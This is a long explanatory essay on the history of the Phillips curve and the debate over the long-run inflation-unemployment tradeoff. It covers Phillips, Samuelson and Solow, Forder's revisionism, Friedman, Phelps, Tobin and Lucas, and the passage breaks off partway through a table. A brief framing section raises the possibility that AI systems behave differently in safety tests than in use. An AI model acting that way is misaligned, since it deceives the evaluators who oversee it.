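# How an Expert Field Recovers When Its Consensus Model Fails: The Phillips Curve and Lessons for AI Alignment Research

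## What is the Phillips curve, and what happened to it?

The Phillips curve is a relation in which inflation is higher when unemployment is lower. Inflation is the yearly rate at which prices in general rise. In the United States it is usually measured by the consumer price index, which tracks the cost of what urban households buy. The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labour force (people who have a job or are looking for one) without work. The curve is named after A. W. Phillips, an economist at the London School of Economics, who found such a relation in nearly a century of British records and published it in 1958.

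Within a few years economists had built the curve into their forecasting models, and in the United States in the 1960s unemployment fell and inflation rose, much as the curve implied. If the relation were permanent, a government could keep unemployment lower for good by accepting somewhat higher inflation, a claim economists call the long-run tradeoff. Most economists abandoned that claim after inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, and came to accept a model in which lower unemployment goes with higher inflation only for a time.

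### The British curve and the American one

Phillips started from supply and demand. A wage is the price of labour, so employers who cannot find enough workers should bid wages up, and quickly. Workers resist cuts, so wages should fall only slowly when jobs are scarce. He therefore expected a bent line, steep at low unemployment and nearly flat at high unemployment. To check, Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, plotted one dot for each year from 1861 to 1913, with unemployment along the bottom and the percentage change in wages up the side. He noticed that wages rose faster when unemployment was on its way down than when it was on its way up. To cancel this out he averaged the years within six bands of unemployment and fitted a curve to the averages:

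wage growth = 9.638 × U^(−1.394) − 0.900

U is the unemployment rate in percent. The formula gives zero wage growth at 5.5 percent unemployment and only about 0.3 percent a year at 4.5 percent. A one-point cut in unemployment raises wage growth far more when unemployment is already low. Going from 2.5 to 1.5 percent unemployment raises wage growth from about 1.8 to about 4.6 percent a year.

The curve from before the First World War fitted later British data strikingly well. From 1925 to 1929 unemployment averaged 10.94 percent and wages fell by 0.60 percent a year, against a fall of 0.56 percent from the curve. In 1956 wages rose 7.9 percent, against 8.0 percent from the curve. But in 1951 wages rose 10.5 percent, against 5.2 percent from the curve, a gap Phillips attributed to soaring import prices after the devaluation of sterling and the outbreak of the Korean War. In the trade cycle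 of 1879 to 1886, the relation hardly appeared until he switched to another wage index. He also got the close match for the 1950s only after relating wages to unemployment seven months earlier, an adjustment he made after seeing the data. Phillips called his conclusions "tentative", and the fit is a little less impressive than a true forecast would have been, but it is still remarkable for two variables over so long a period.

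The American economist Irving Fisher had published a similar finding for the United States before Phillips, in 1926, as Gordon recalls in *The History of the Phillips Curve*, but Fisher thought inflation caused changes in unemployment, not the other way round.

Phillips's curve is about wages, but governments mostly worry about prices. In *The Evolution and Policy Implications of Phillips Curve Analysis*, Humphrey links the two through the assumption that firms set prices as a fixed markup on the labour cost of each unit they produce. If wages rise 3 percent and each worker produces 2 percent more, labour cost per unit rises about 1 percent, and so do prices. Phillips calculated that if productivity grew 2 percent a year, Britain could have stable prices with unemployment a little under 2.5 percent.

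Samuelson and Solow (1960) then repeated the exercise with American data in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, plotting yearly changes in manufacturing hourly earnings against unemployment. They found the first look "discouraging". From 1933 to 1941, wages had mostly risen despite mass unemployment. Most other peacetime years followed a pattern, but it had shifted over time. Wage growth of 2 to 3 percent went with about 3 percent unemployment early in the century, but with 5 or 6 percent unemployment after 1946.

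From this they sketched a curve for prices and marked two points on it, one with stable prices and about 5.5 percent unemployment, the other with 3 percent unemployment and prices rising about 4.5 percent a year. Their caption called the curve a "menu of choice", but they warned that it described only the next few years and that policy itself might shift it. How literally their readers took the menu is still disputed. Forder, in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, denies that economists of the 1960s read the paper as a case for inflation.

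### One equation

Phillips's formula has no place for what people expect prices to do. Yet a worker who wants 2 percent more purchasing power, and who expects prices to rise 5 percent, will ask for about 7. An employer who expects competitors to charge more can afford to agree. A more general version of the curve allows for this:

inflation = c × expected inflation + d

The term d rises as unemployment falls. The expectations coefficient, c, is the share of expected inflation that passes into actual inflation. Phillips in effect set c to zero, because he thought the cost of living affected wages only when import prices rose sharply.

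Suppose a government holds unemployment low enough for d to add 1 percentage point every year. Inflation starts at zero, and people expect each year's inflation to equal the previous year's. If c is 0.45, inflation is 1 percent in the first year and 0.45 × 1 + 1, or 1.45 percent, in the second. It then rises to 1.65 and 1.74 percent, and settles at about 1.8 percent. If c is 1, inflation is 1 percent in the first year, 2 percent in the second and 10 percent in the tenth, and it keeps rising for as long as the government holds unemployment at that level.

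The general rule takes one line of algebra. Once inflation is steady, people expect what they get, so expected and actual inflation are the same number. Put that number on both sides of the equation and solve:

steady inflation = d / (1 − c)

With d at 1 and c at 0.45, the steady inflation rate is 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8 percent. With c at 0.9 it is 10 percent, which is a much worse tradeoff, but inflation does stop rising. With c at exactly 1, the denominator is zero and no steady rate exists unless d is also zero. The dispute over a long-run tradeoff is therefore about whether c equals 1, because any value below 1 means that permanently higher inflation goes with permanently lower unemployment. The economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that c is 1, and in 1971 Thomas Sargent gave a reason to distrust the statistical tests that found a lower value.

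Everyone in this dispute could accept a short-run tradeoff, because in any single year, with expectations already formed, a higher d means higher inflation whatever c is. But c affects how much unemployment is needed later to bring inflation back down. Suppose c is 1 and the government stops after five years, with inflation at 5 percent. Letting d go back to zero only keeps inflation at 5 percent. On the same assumptions, returning to stable prices takes five years with d at minus 1, which means five years of unusually high unemployment.

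The unemployment rate at which d is zero is called the natural rate of unemployment. If c is 1, inflation neither rises nor falls when unemployment is at the natural rate, barring sudden cost changes. The economist Kevin Hoover describes the natural rate as compatible with any rate of inflation once workers have had time to adjust their expectations. The long-run Phillips curve is then a vertical line. Slack means unused labour and productive capacity, and economists often measure it as unemployment above the natural rate.

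The natural rate can change and is not necessarily desirable. Economists can't observe it directly, so they infer it from how inflation behaves, and their estimates can be far off. In the 1960s, forecasters took 4 percent unemployment to be full employment. Later estimates put the natural rate of the mid-1960s at 5.5 to 6 percent, according to *Friedman and Phelps on the Phillips Curve* (Gordon, 2018).

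### What happened in the United States

The table gives every second year from 1961 to 1983. The inflation and unemployment figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Inflation is the change in the yearly average of the Consumer Price Index, from *Historical Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2021). Unemployment is the yearly average rate, from *Where can I find the unemployment rate for previous years?* (2012).

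| Year | Inflation (%) | Unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| 1963 | 1.3 | 5.7 |
| 1965 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 1967 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 1969 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 1971 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 1973 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| 1975 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| 1977 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| 1979 | 11.3 | 5.8 |
| 1981 | 10.3 | 7.6 |
| 1983 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

In the first five rows, unemployment falls and inflation rises at each step, as in a textbook Phillips curve. After that the pattern breaks down. Unemployment was nearly the same in 1963, 1971 and 1979 (5.7, 5.9 and 5.8 percent), but inflation was 1.3, 4.4 and 11.3 percent, so no single Phillips curve can pass through all three points.

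A sign of trouble had already appeared during the good years. From 1966 to 1969, unemployment barely moved, going from 3.8 to 3.5 percent, while inflation rose from 2.9 percent to 3.1, 4.2 and then 5.5 percent. Gordon estimates that Samuelson and Solow's curve implied steady inflation of about 3 percent at that level of unemployment. When c is 1 or close to it, the equation predicts that inflation will keep climbing while unemployment stays low. Four years of data are too few to distinguish a c of 1 from 0.9, but they are hard to reconcile with 0.45.

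The 1970s also brought stagflation, which is high inflation and high unemployment at the same time. The standard example is 1975, when inflation was 9.1 percent and unemployment was 8.5 percent. Changing expectations can explain why inflation is high at a given unemployment rate, but they less easily explain why it jumped from 6.2 percent in 1973 to 11.0 percent in 1974 while unemployment was rising. Economists turned to supply shocks to explain the jump. These are sudden changes in costs that move inflation without a change in demand, and the main one was in oil. People cannot quickly cut back on fuel, so when its price jumps they spend more on it and have less left for everything else. As Gordon explains, other prices and wages do not fall fast enough to make up the difference, so firms sell less and lay people off while the price index is rising. Supply shocks are the third term in the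 equation.

This makes the 1970s a messy test, because a believer in a long-run tradeoff could blame oil for what happened in 1974 and 1975. Oil cannot explain the late 1960s, when inflation climbed year after year before any such shock, so those years are better evidence on whether c equals 1.

Federal Reserve History's *The Great Inflation* dates the episode from January 1965 to December 1982, with twelve-month inflation peaking at close to 15 percent in March 1980. Disinflation, a slowing in the rise of prices, came when the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, raised interest rates sharply under its chairman Paul Volcker. Inflation fell from 13.5 percent in 1980 to 3.2 percent in 1983. St. Louis Fed's *The Great Inflation* (2012) lists the consequences, including two recessions, unemployment above 10 percent and almost 25,000 business failures in 1982 alone. Inflation fell while unemployment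 was high, which fits the short-run curve quite well, but the idea that the curve stays in place had failed.

### Alignment research and its working assumptions

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Like any field, it depends on working assumptions, claims that researchers rely on when choosing methods and don't retest each time. In the 1960s, economists who put the Phillips curve at the centre of their forecasting models assumed that the curve was steady. Many alignment researchers who study the insides of neural networks have chosen their tools based on an assumption about how neurons store concepts, and many who test AI systems for safety have assumed that a system behaves in a test as it will in use. Researchers now have reason to doubt both assumptions. Economists faced this kind of problem long enough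 ago that we can look up who noticed first, who changed their minds, and how many years passed before anyone acted on it.

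## Did economists really believe in a fixed tradeoff?

Textbooks often present the history of the Phillips curve as an error that was later corrected. In this account, Phillips finds the curve in 1958. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, both Keynesians (economists who hold that a government can raise employment by raising total spending), offer it to governments as a menu of combinations of inflation and unemployment. Governments choose low unemployment with some inflation. In 1968 Milton Friedman answers that people will come to expect the inflation, so the curve will shift, and events in the 1970s prove him right. Thomas Sargent told the story this way in 1999, writing that Samuelson and Solow "urged raising inflation to reduce unemployment". Humphrey (1986), in a history for the Federal Reserve, described a widespread belief in "a stable enduring tradeoff" from which the authorities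 could choose.

Anyone who wants to learn from the mistake needs to know who made it, and on that the usual story is a poor guide.

### The case that the story is a myth

In *Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth* (2014), the Oxford economist James Forder rejects nearly every part of the standard account. He read some twenty years of writing on wages and inflation and found that economists of the time were much less naive than their successors describe.

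The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen and the Americans Lawrence Klein and Arthur Goldberger studied how wages move with unemployment before Phillips did, and most authors who cited Phillips in the few years after his work appeared did so to disagree with him. Goodhart (2018), in *Book Review*, finds this part of the book convincing. According to Goodhart, Phillips contributed a simplification. Other researchers explained wages by union strength, profits and ideas of fairness as well as unemployment. Phillips used only unemployment and suggested that its relation to wages had been stable for generations.

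Economists also knew about expectations before Friedman. When Samuelson and Solow presented their paper at a conference in December 1959, the economist Abba Lerner commented that once people have adjusted to rising prices, inflation must go "faster and faster" just to hold output steady. This was the core of the objection Friedman made eight years later.

Goodhart thinks Forder claims too much here. Economists of the time knew that expected inflation pushes up wages, but Goodhart argues that most of them missed that inflation would keep rising for as long as unemployment stayed too low. That is, they accepted that the expectations coefficient c is above zero but did not see that it might be 1. Still, Lerner was probably not alone, since Samuelson and Solow wrote in 1960 that "some other economists" expected inflation to accelerate unless someone stopped it.

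Forder's most surprising claim is that hardly anyone in the 1960s used the curve to argue for inflation. To check this, he traced how economists cited Samuelson and Solow's paper up to about 1968. Many cited it as bad news. Alvin Hansen, a leading American Keynesian, took it to mean that full employment and stable prices would be hard to achieve together. Others cited it to show that the American curve was unstable, and the standard survey of inflation theory mentioned the paper only to report that the curve had shifted after the war. Forder admits that his list is incomplete, but he found no author who had concluded from the paper that inflation was a good way to raise employment. Phillips himself came closest, in 1962, when he discussed the American estimates as a possible guide to policy and called them too optimistic.

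Hoover (2014), in *The Genesis of Samuelson and Solow's Price-Inflation Phillips Curve*, agrees that the paper's influence on policy is "largely a myth". A search of economics articles in the journal archive JSTOR found 50 that used the term "Phillips curve" between 1958 and 1967, and 4,517 from 1968 to 2014, a rise from 5 articles a year to almost 100. This is decent evidence that the name caught on late, but weaker evidence about what economists believed, because there were fewer journals in the 1960s and economists can rely on a relation without calling it by that name. Hoover's *A Review of James Forder's Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth* (2015) calls Forder's book an "important history".

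### A menu with warnings attached

Samuelson and Solow were mainly trying to explain why American prices had crept upward from 1955 to 1958 although factories had spare capacity and jobs were not especially plentiful. Prices should not rise in those conditions if inflation is caused by too much spending, which economists call demand-pull. One rival explanation was cost-push, in which unions and large firms raise wages and prices even when demand is slack. Most of the paper is about how hard it is to tell the two apart.

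The famous diagram comes near the end. Samuelson and Solow called the numbers behind it "guesses", and wrote that it would be wrong to think the menu "will maintain its same shape in the longer run". They wrote that a few years of high unemployment could shift the curve down by lowering people's expectations of inflation, but could also shift it up by leaving many workers cut off from the job market. Elsewhere in the paper, they wrote that high demand and rising prices affect "attitudes, expectations, even institutions" in ways that make more inflation likely. They wrote "We leave it as an open question" about whether steady low unemployment would make inflation accelerate, which is the question of whether c equals 1.

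Schwarzer, in *Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips Curve and the “Menu of Choice”*, takes a position between Forder and the textbooks. On this reading, the diagram measured a problem. If cost-push forces raise prices before everyone has a job, full employment brings some inflation, and a government would be better off without the tradeoff. But Schwarzer also notes that all three commentators at the 1959 conference read Samuelson and Solow's paper as offering a choice. One of them, Joseph Pechman, spoke of the "terms of trade" between unemployment and stable prices.

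Solow later accepted part of the criticism. He wrote in 2002 that "the prosecution has a case too", because the paper's qualifications were only qualifications and a reader would still come away with the idea of a menu. This seems right, since people remember the diagram even though the caveats take up more space.

Two other recollections of Solow's are probably about Phillips's British data, so they are weaker evidence that he believed in a fixed American tradeoff than they first appear. In an alumni magazine in the late 1970s, he recalled Samuelson asking whether the curve looked like a "reversible relation", meaning one that an economy could move along in both directions. Both men were inclined to think so. Forder notes that they were looking at Phillips's British diagrams, and that Solow went straight on to contrast them with the less stable American data. In their 1960 paper, Samuelson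 and Solow called it "overhasty" to treat the American relation as reversible. Econlib (2013) quotes Solow, from a biography of John Kenneth Galbraith, describing a relation that "did not appear to be a short-run transient affair". This also sounds like a description of Phillips's century of data. Still, it shows that the British result impressed Solow, which probably had some influence on how he saw the American curve.

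### What Samuelson told politicians

An economist's policy advice can also show what they believe, not just their journal articles. Phil Magness, in *Historical Revision and the alleged “myth” of an exploitable Phillips Curve*, calls Forder's approach "exonerative history", written to clear Samuelson of blame. Magness was answering Forder's earlier papers, shortly before the book came out, and he draws mostly on Samuelson's work as an adviser.

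In December 1961 Samuelson testified to a congressional committee on unemployment. He brought up the Phillips curve, handed over a copy of the 1960 paper, and recommended "expansionary fiscal and monetary measures" along with job training. In 1964 an advisory group he led told President Johnson that tolerating high unemployment was one way to keep prices stable, but that the group rejected this "solution". In a public debate in 1967 he called the curve "one of the most important concepts of our times" and added, "Macroeconomic policy can determine where you are on the Phillips curve."

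Magness also disagrees with Forder about why Samuelson and Solow discussed shifts in the curve. Forder thinks the discussion shows that they doubted the curve, while Magness takes it as a sign of confidence, because their paper ends by listing policies, including wage and price controls and antitrust law, that might push the curve "downward and to the left". On this reading, Samuelson thought policy could shift the curve as well as move the economy along it.

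Magness concedes that Forder is right "in a very narrow sense" about the 1960 text, and that Samuelson did not want inflation for its own sake, so the two disagree less than the tone suggests. Both say Samuelson wanted low unemployment, expected some inflation to come with it, and hoped other policies would reduce the inflation. They disagree about whether this counts as exploiting a tradeoff. Magness has the stronger case, because showing Congress the curve while telling it to expand demand is using the curve. It is less clear that Samuelson thought the tradeoff was permanent. The best evidence that he did is his remark, in the 1967 debate, about the trouble with having a "bad short- or long-run curve", which implies that he believed a long-run curve existed and that some were better than others.

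Hoover grants that Samuelson and Solow saw their curve as relevant to policy. He also grants that they surely used it in their government work, since in 1962 Solow was on the staff of the president's economic council and Samuelson was a consultant to it. But Hoover thinks these Keynesians would have recommended much the same policies if nobody had ever drawn a Phillips curve.

Goodhart recalls that economists in the British civil service knew about the curve in the 1960s, but nobody argued for more inflation to get more jobs. In his account, someone would estimate how much unemployment stable prices required, everyone would agree that it was unacceptable, and they would turn to incomes policy, meaning government limits on wage and price increases. Goodhart offers this as a reason to doubt Forder, but it supports Forder on the question of who wanted inflation.

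### What official advisers wrote

The strongest evidence for the usual story comes from the American government. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, helps write the annual *Economic Report of the President*. In *The Evolution of Economic Understanding and Postwar Stabilization Policy*, Romer and Romer (2002) compared these Reports and the Federal Reserve's records across five decades. They relied on documents from the time because later theories tend to change what people remember.

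Officials in the 1950s did not believe in a long-run tradeoff. If anything, they thought that pushing unemployment too low would cause inflation and then a slump. In 1958 Federal Reserve chairman William McChesney Martin warned that renewed inflation might cut unemployment briefly and then raise it "for a long time to come".

The 1962 Report, the first under President Kennedy, set a target of 4 percent unemployment. By 1967 unemployment was below that, and the Council wrote that the economy was in the "range of trade-off between falling unemployment and rising prices". It said the country therefore had to "rank the advantages of fuller employment against the disadvantages of rising prices". The 1969 Report charted inflation against unemployment for 1954 to 1968 and described a "fairly close association" between the two. The Council wrote that how fully to use the economy's capacity was "a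 social judgment".

In the passages that Romer and Romer quote, the Council asked readers to weigh a level of unemployment against a rate of inflation, which makes little sense if the rate will not hold steady. The Council did not call the tradeoff permanent there, but nothing in the passages suggests that inflation would keep rising. The 1969 Report appeared after Friedman had published his objection, and the Council dropped this language only in 1970, under a new administration.

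Romer and Romer found no explicit statement of a long-run tradeoff in the Federal Reserve's records from the 1960s, and as late as 1966 Martin was still saying the opposite. But they conclude that Federal Reserve officials thought much as the Council did. Early in 1968, with unemployment at 3.7 percent, members of the Federal Reserve's policy committee worried that inflation would persist, but they forecast a fall rather than a rise.

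This is an inference, and a different belief would have produced the same forecast. Someone who accepted that inflation accelerates when unemployment is below the natural rate, but who thought that rate was 3.5 percent, would also have seen no danger in 3.7 percent unemployment. Romer and Romer acknowledge that the Fed's forecasts fit a natural-rate model only if the natural rate was extremely low. We can't tell from the records whether officials lacked the concept or had the wrong number, and either would have led them to the same policy.

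Mazumder (2015), reviewing Forder's *Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth* for the economic history site EH.net, argues that policymakers' public silence is weak evidence that they didn't believe in a tradeoff, because a central banker who praised inflation in public would be ending a career. Mazumder accepts that Samuelson and Solow were not out to promote inflation and that Friedman was not the first to bring in expectations, but holds that the curve's presence in the Economic Reports is proof that policymakers used it. The argument about silence works well for speeches but less well for the Federal Reserve's minutes, which the committee at first meant to keep confidential and later released only after five years. Members could speak fairly freely in them, yet nobody argued for a long-run tradeoff.

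### What the consensus was

The "old consensus" can refer to three different things. If it means what theorists wrote, there was no consensus. The best-known American paper on the curve left open whether the tradeoff was fixed, and its critics gave different answers.

Economists could write that expectations might shift the curve and still assume a long-run tradeoff in the equations they estimated. Anyone who forecast with a c below 1 was making that assumption, whether or not they would have defended it in an argument. Robert Gordon, who later changed his mind, was among the economists whose estimates of c were well below 1.

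Official advisers went furthest. They told presidents and the public that the country could choose among combinations of unemployment and inflation, and they left out most of the theorists' warnings.

So "consensus model" can fairly mean a working assumption, shared by forecasters and advisers, that inflation would stay moderate with unemployment at about 4 percent. Few people defended this assumption as a theory, and Forder is right that almost nobody advocated inflation. But it guided the advice economists gave, and it failed in the late 1960s.

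The economists of 1960 wrote careful caveats in their article, but the models and the Reports included the curve without them. The usual story leaves this out and blames a crude belief in a fixed law, which wrongly implies that careful caveats are enough to protect a field from the same error. Researchers who check only which assumptions their colleagues would endorse will miss any that their colleagues all rely on without endorsing.

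In *The Phillips curve myth*, Forder worries about a different lesson. He suggests that policymakers have learned from the story to treat any easing of the fight against inflation as a return to the 1970s, and that some central banks repeat it because it adds to their authority. Goutsmedt, in *James Forder, Macroeconomics and the Phillips Curve Myth*, accepts most of the debunking but wishes Forder had pursued this point. Many economists blame the inflation of the 1970s on the false idea of a long-run tradeoff, and if few people held that idea in its crude form, part of the explanation is missing. Goutsmedt also objects that Forder passes over how quickly Friedman's address became famous. Friedman can be credited with changing the profession's mind even if he was not the first to have the idea.

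The story seems to date from the 1970s. The first clear claims Forder found that Samuelson and Solow had persuaded the profession to accept a tradeoff are from 1977, just after Friedman gave a Nobel lecture on the subject. By then even participants were misremembering. In 1978 Richard Lipsey, who had worked on the curve from the start, admitted that in a 1965 paper he had forgotten his own earlier cautions and adopted Samuelson and Solow's view. Forder checked the 1965 paper and found little enthusiasm for inflation and no mention of Samuelson and Solow.

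## Who predicted the failure, and on what grounds?

Milton Friedman of the University of Chicago gave the best-known warning in his presidential address to the American Economic Association on 29 December 1967, when the Phillips curve still seemed to hold. Edmund Phelps had published a similar argument four months earlier. Both men reasoned mainly from what workers and firms would want to do. In his Nobel lecture, *Inflation and Unemployment* (1976), Friedman recalled that he had doubted the stable curve "primarily on theoretical rather than empirical grounds".

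### Friedman's argument

Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, said that a central bank cannot hold down interest rates or unemployment for more than a short time. He started with interest rates because many of his listeners already accepted that point from experience. After the war, central banks in several countries had tried to keep rates low by creating money, and had given up when this caused inflation. He then argued that unemployment works the same way.

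Friedman thought Phillips was wrong to look at nominal wages, which are wages in dollars or pounds, because workers and employers care about real wages, meaning what the money will buy. The two move together only while people expect stable prices. Friedman's example was Brazil, where people had come to expect prices to rise by more than 75 percent a year. When the government got inflation down to about 45 percent, wages kept rising faster than prices for a while, and unemployment jumped.

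He then supposed that a central bank aims for 3 percent unemployment when the natural rate is higher and prices have been stable. The bank makes the money supply grow faster, so people spend more. Firms' selling prices respond sooner than wages do. Say prices rise 3 percent and wages 2 percent (the numbers are not Friedman's). Labour is now about 1 percent cheaper for a firm relative to its prices, so the firm hires. Workers still assume that prices are stable, so they see a 2 percent raise, and more of them take jobs or work longer hours. Employment can rise only because firms judge the wage against the new prices while workers still judge it against the old ones.

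Workers then notice that prices have risen and ask for raises to match. Real wages climb back, firms lose their reason to hire extra workers, and unemployment returns to the natural rate. But inflation does not return to zero, because everyone now expects it and builds it into wages. To get back to 3 percent unemployment, the central bank has to surprise people again with still higher inflation. This happens when the expectations coefficient c is 1. Friedman thought his opponents had confused high inflation with rising inflation: "A rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment, a high rate will not."

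He was much less sure about timing. His "personal judgment" was that the first effects of higher inflation last two to five years and that full adjustment takes a couple of decades. He also said that nobody had a good way to estimate the natural rate, and that it changes, partly because of laws such as the minimum wage, so he thought a central bank could not safely aim even at the natural rate. He wanted the bank to ignore unemployment and make the money supply grow at a steady, announced rate of about 3 to 5 percent a year.

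### Phelps's route, and a different policy

According to Gordon, Phelps assumed in his 1967 paper that c is 1 and that expected inflation gradually follows actual inflation, without modeling workers or firms. These assumptions make the long-run curve vertical, as in Friedman's address. Phelps added a measure of how much society dislikes unemployment and inflation, and asked which policy would be best.

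The answer depends on how much weight society gives to the future. If it cares about the future as much as the present, the government should bring inflation down to its ideal rate, even if that means a period of high unemployment. If it cares less about the future, some extra employment now can be worth permanently higher inflation later. In the example from the opening section, five years of low unemployment left inflation stuck at 5 percent. Friedman wanted central banks not to attempt such a trade. Phelps thought a society might reasonably accept the 5 percent in exchange for the extra employment. By the same logic, a country that already has too much inflation might reasonably choose to live with it rather than go through the recession needed to end it.

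In 1968 Phelps described the missing behaviour. Some workers are always between jobs because they have quit to look for better pay elsewhere. When a firm raises wages, its workers stay, not knowing that every other firm has done the same. Unemployment falls until they find out. In Phelps's version both workers and firms are mistaken, whereas in Friedman's only the workers are.

*The historical place of the 'Friedman-Phelps' expectations critique* (Forder, 2008) even says that Phelps advocated exploiting the Phillips curve. That is fair if it means accepting a temporary gain in exchange for a lasting loss. An economist could therefore accept that c is 1 and still want an active government. Few people seem to have noticed this at the time. Gordon thinks Phelps's paper had less influence than Friedman's address partly because it was a "thicket of equations" in a British journal.

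### How new was it?

Forder has collected many warnings besides Abba Lerner's of 1959. Dennis Robertson, a Cambridge economist, wrote in 1922 that the stimulus of rising prices is "partly founded in illusion", because workers accept a lower real reward than they intended. The *Journal of Commerce*, a business newspaper, predicted in a 1957 editorial that inflation would stop creating jobs once wages routinely rose to match it. Gottfried Haberler of Harvard wrote in 1960 that inflationary policy could work only if "unions, and everybody else, could be fooled indefinitely". In 1963 Martin Bronfenbrenner drew a family of Phillips curves, with a higher curve for a more inflationary policy.

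Forder concludes that the point was banal by the late 1960s, and says he would not know where to find anyone who denied it. In the works usually cited, neither Friedman nor Phelps claimed to have discovered it. But Forder overstates how widely economists accepted it. Leeson (2000), in *The Rise of the Natural-Rate of Unemployment Model*, reports that Paul Samuelson, the most prominent Keynesian in America, worked through such an argument at a blackboard in the academic year 1964–65 and dismissed it as doubtful. This was two or three years before Friedman's address.

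Everyone could agree that low unemployment will not last if it depends on deceiving people. Forder's more useful observation is that Friedman added the unstated assumption that it depends only on deception. Keynesians had never believed this. In their view, many of the unemployed would gladly work at the going wage but cannot find a job, so when spending rises, firms can hire them without anyone being deceived.

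### The Keynesian replies

Friedman's opponents could have attacked that assumption, but most did not. In lectures of 1968 and 1969, Robert Solow tested whether expected inflation passes fully into actual inflation, found that it does not, and thought Friedman was clearly mistaken. Forder points out that Solow and others who argued this rarely explained why the pass-through should stay incomplete, so they came to look as if they thought people would misjudge inflation forever. Sargent (2017), in *Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Milton Friedman's Presidential Address*, recounts how economists later agreed with Friedman that the curve shifts by the full amount of expected inflation.

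Keynesians had known of a better reason for a long-run tradeoff since the 1950s. Employers find it very hard to cut wages in dollars. James Tobin of Yale based his own presidential address to the same association on this point in 1971, and it was published in 1972. Kling, in *James Tobin's Presidential Address*, recalls the argument as a story about two industries. Demand shifts from one to the other. Wages rise in the growing industry but do not fall in the shrinking one, which lays people off, so the economy has both inflation and unemployment. Higher inflation lowers the real wage in the shrinking industry without any cut in dollar wages, and fewer people lose their jobs.

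An example shows why this survives Friedman's objection. Suppose that, to keep everyone employed, wages in the shrinking industry must grow 2 points more slowly than average, and wages in the growing one 2 points faster. If average wage growth is zero, the shrinking industry needs a 2 percent pay cut, which its workers refuse. If average wages and prices both rise 3 percent, its workers get a 1 percent raise and the problem goes away, even if everyone correctly expected the 3 percent. Workers need not be confused to refuse a pay cut but accept the same loss through higher prices. As Keynes pointed out in 1936, a pay cut in one industry puts its workers behind everyone else, while a rise in prices affects all workers alike.

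But in this example 2 percent inflation is already enough, and 10 percent would save no more jobs. Tobin's mechanism gives a long-run curve that slopes at low inflation and is vertical at higher inflation. In the equation, c can be 1 while the natural rate is higher when inflation is close to zero. This is a good argument for not aiming at zero inflation, but a poor defence of the policies of the 1970s, because American inflation was then mostly well above the range where the mechanism applies.

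Paul Krugman, in a column excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, remembers that his fellow graduate students saw the address as Tobin's "last stand", and argues that Tobin's view now looks right for low inflation. The San Francisco Fed's *Nobel Views on Inflation and Unemployment* reports that almost all economists accept Friedman's view that there is no long-run tradeoff. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Tobin's argument matters only over a small range of inflation rates.

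Friedman's critics also attacked the idea that people are fooled. The government publishes the price index every month, as Gordon notes, and workers see prices whenever they shop, so it is hard to believe that they stay mistaken for years. Friedman's account also cannot explain layoffs, because in it people work less only by choice. These are strong objections to his mechanism, but they do not restore the long-run tradeoff. Wages set in multi-year contracts will lag behind prices even if everybody reads the index, and the gain in employment disappears once the contracts catch up. Gordon's own later model keeps the natural rate without assuming that workers are fooled.

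### Lucas's producers

In 1972 Robert Lucas, then at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to explain how people who make good use of their information could still respond to inflation by producing more. In Gordon's summary, Lucas replaced workers and firms with "yeoman farmers", each of whom produces and sells one good. A farmer immediately sees the price of his own good but not the general price level. If his price goes up, he can't tell whether more people want his good, which would be a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which would not.

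The best he can do is go by past experience. Let θ (theta) be the share of past price surprises that were particular to his own good:

θ = own-price variance / (own-price variance + general-price variance)

Variance measures how large the surprises have typically been. If his price rises 5 percent more than he expected, he treats θ × 5 percent as a real improvement and raises output in response. If the two kinds of surprise have been equally large, θ is one half and he responds to 2.5 percent. In a country where general surprises have had nine times the variance, θ is one tenth and he responds to 0.5 percent. Lucas used this to explain why inflation raises output much less in a country like Argentina, with its long history of monetary upheaval, than in the United States.

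The farmers in this model have rational expectations, which means they forecast as well as they can given their information and how the economy actually works. They make mistakes, but not the same mistake every year. In Friedman's and Phelps's models, people judged future inflation from past inflation, so a government could keep inflation above what they expected by raising it every year. In Lucas's model, people would notice the pattern and expect the increases. The British economist John Hicks had made this point in 1967, in a passage Forder quotes: "acceleration of inflation can be expected too." Lucas and his followers also concluded that predictable monetary policy cannot affect output at all, a claim discussed in a later section.

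Lucas's model also implies that a government weakens the tradeoff by using it repeatedly. Frequent general price surprises make θ smaller, so each surprise has less effect than the one before.

### The Lucas critique

In a paper drafted in 1973 and published in 1976, Lucas turned this into a general objection to how economists advised governments. Relations estimated under one policy can stop holding when the policy changes, because people adapt to the new one. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

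Suppose the natural rate is 5 percent and the true relation is

inflation = expected inflation + (5 − U)

where U is the unemployment rate. For many years the central bank keeps inflation at 1 percent on average. Whenever inflation drifts up or down it is back the next year, so 1 percent is the best forecast anyone can make, and everyone makes it. In years when unemployment is 6, 5 and 4 percent, inflation is 0, 1 and 2 percent. An economist who plots these years finds that inflation = 6 − U, with a perfect fit.

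A new government reads off the line that it can have 3 percent unemployment with 3 percent inflation, and holds unemployment at 3 percent. After the first year, people see that 1 percent is now a bad forecast of inflation and start to expect the previous year's rate.

| Year of new policy | Expected inflation (%) | Inflation from the old line (%) | Actual inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
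| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

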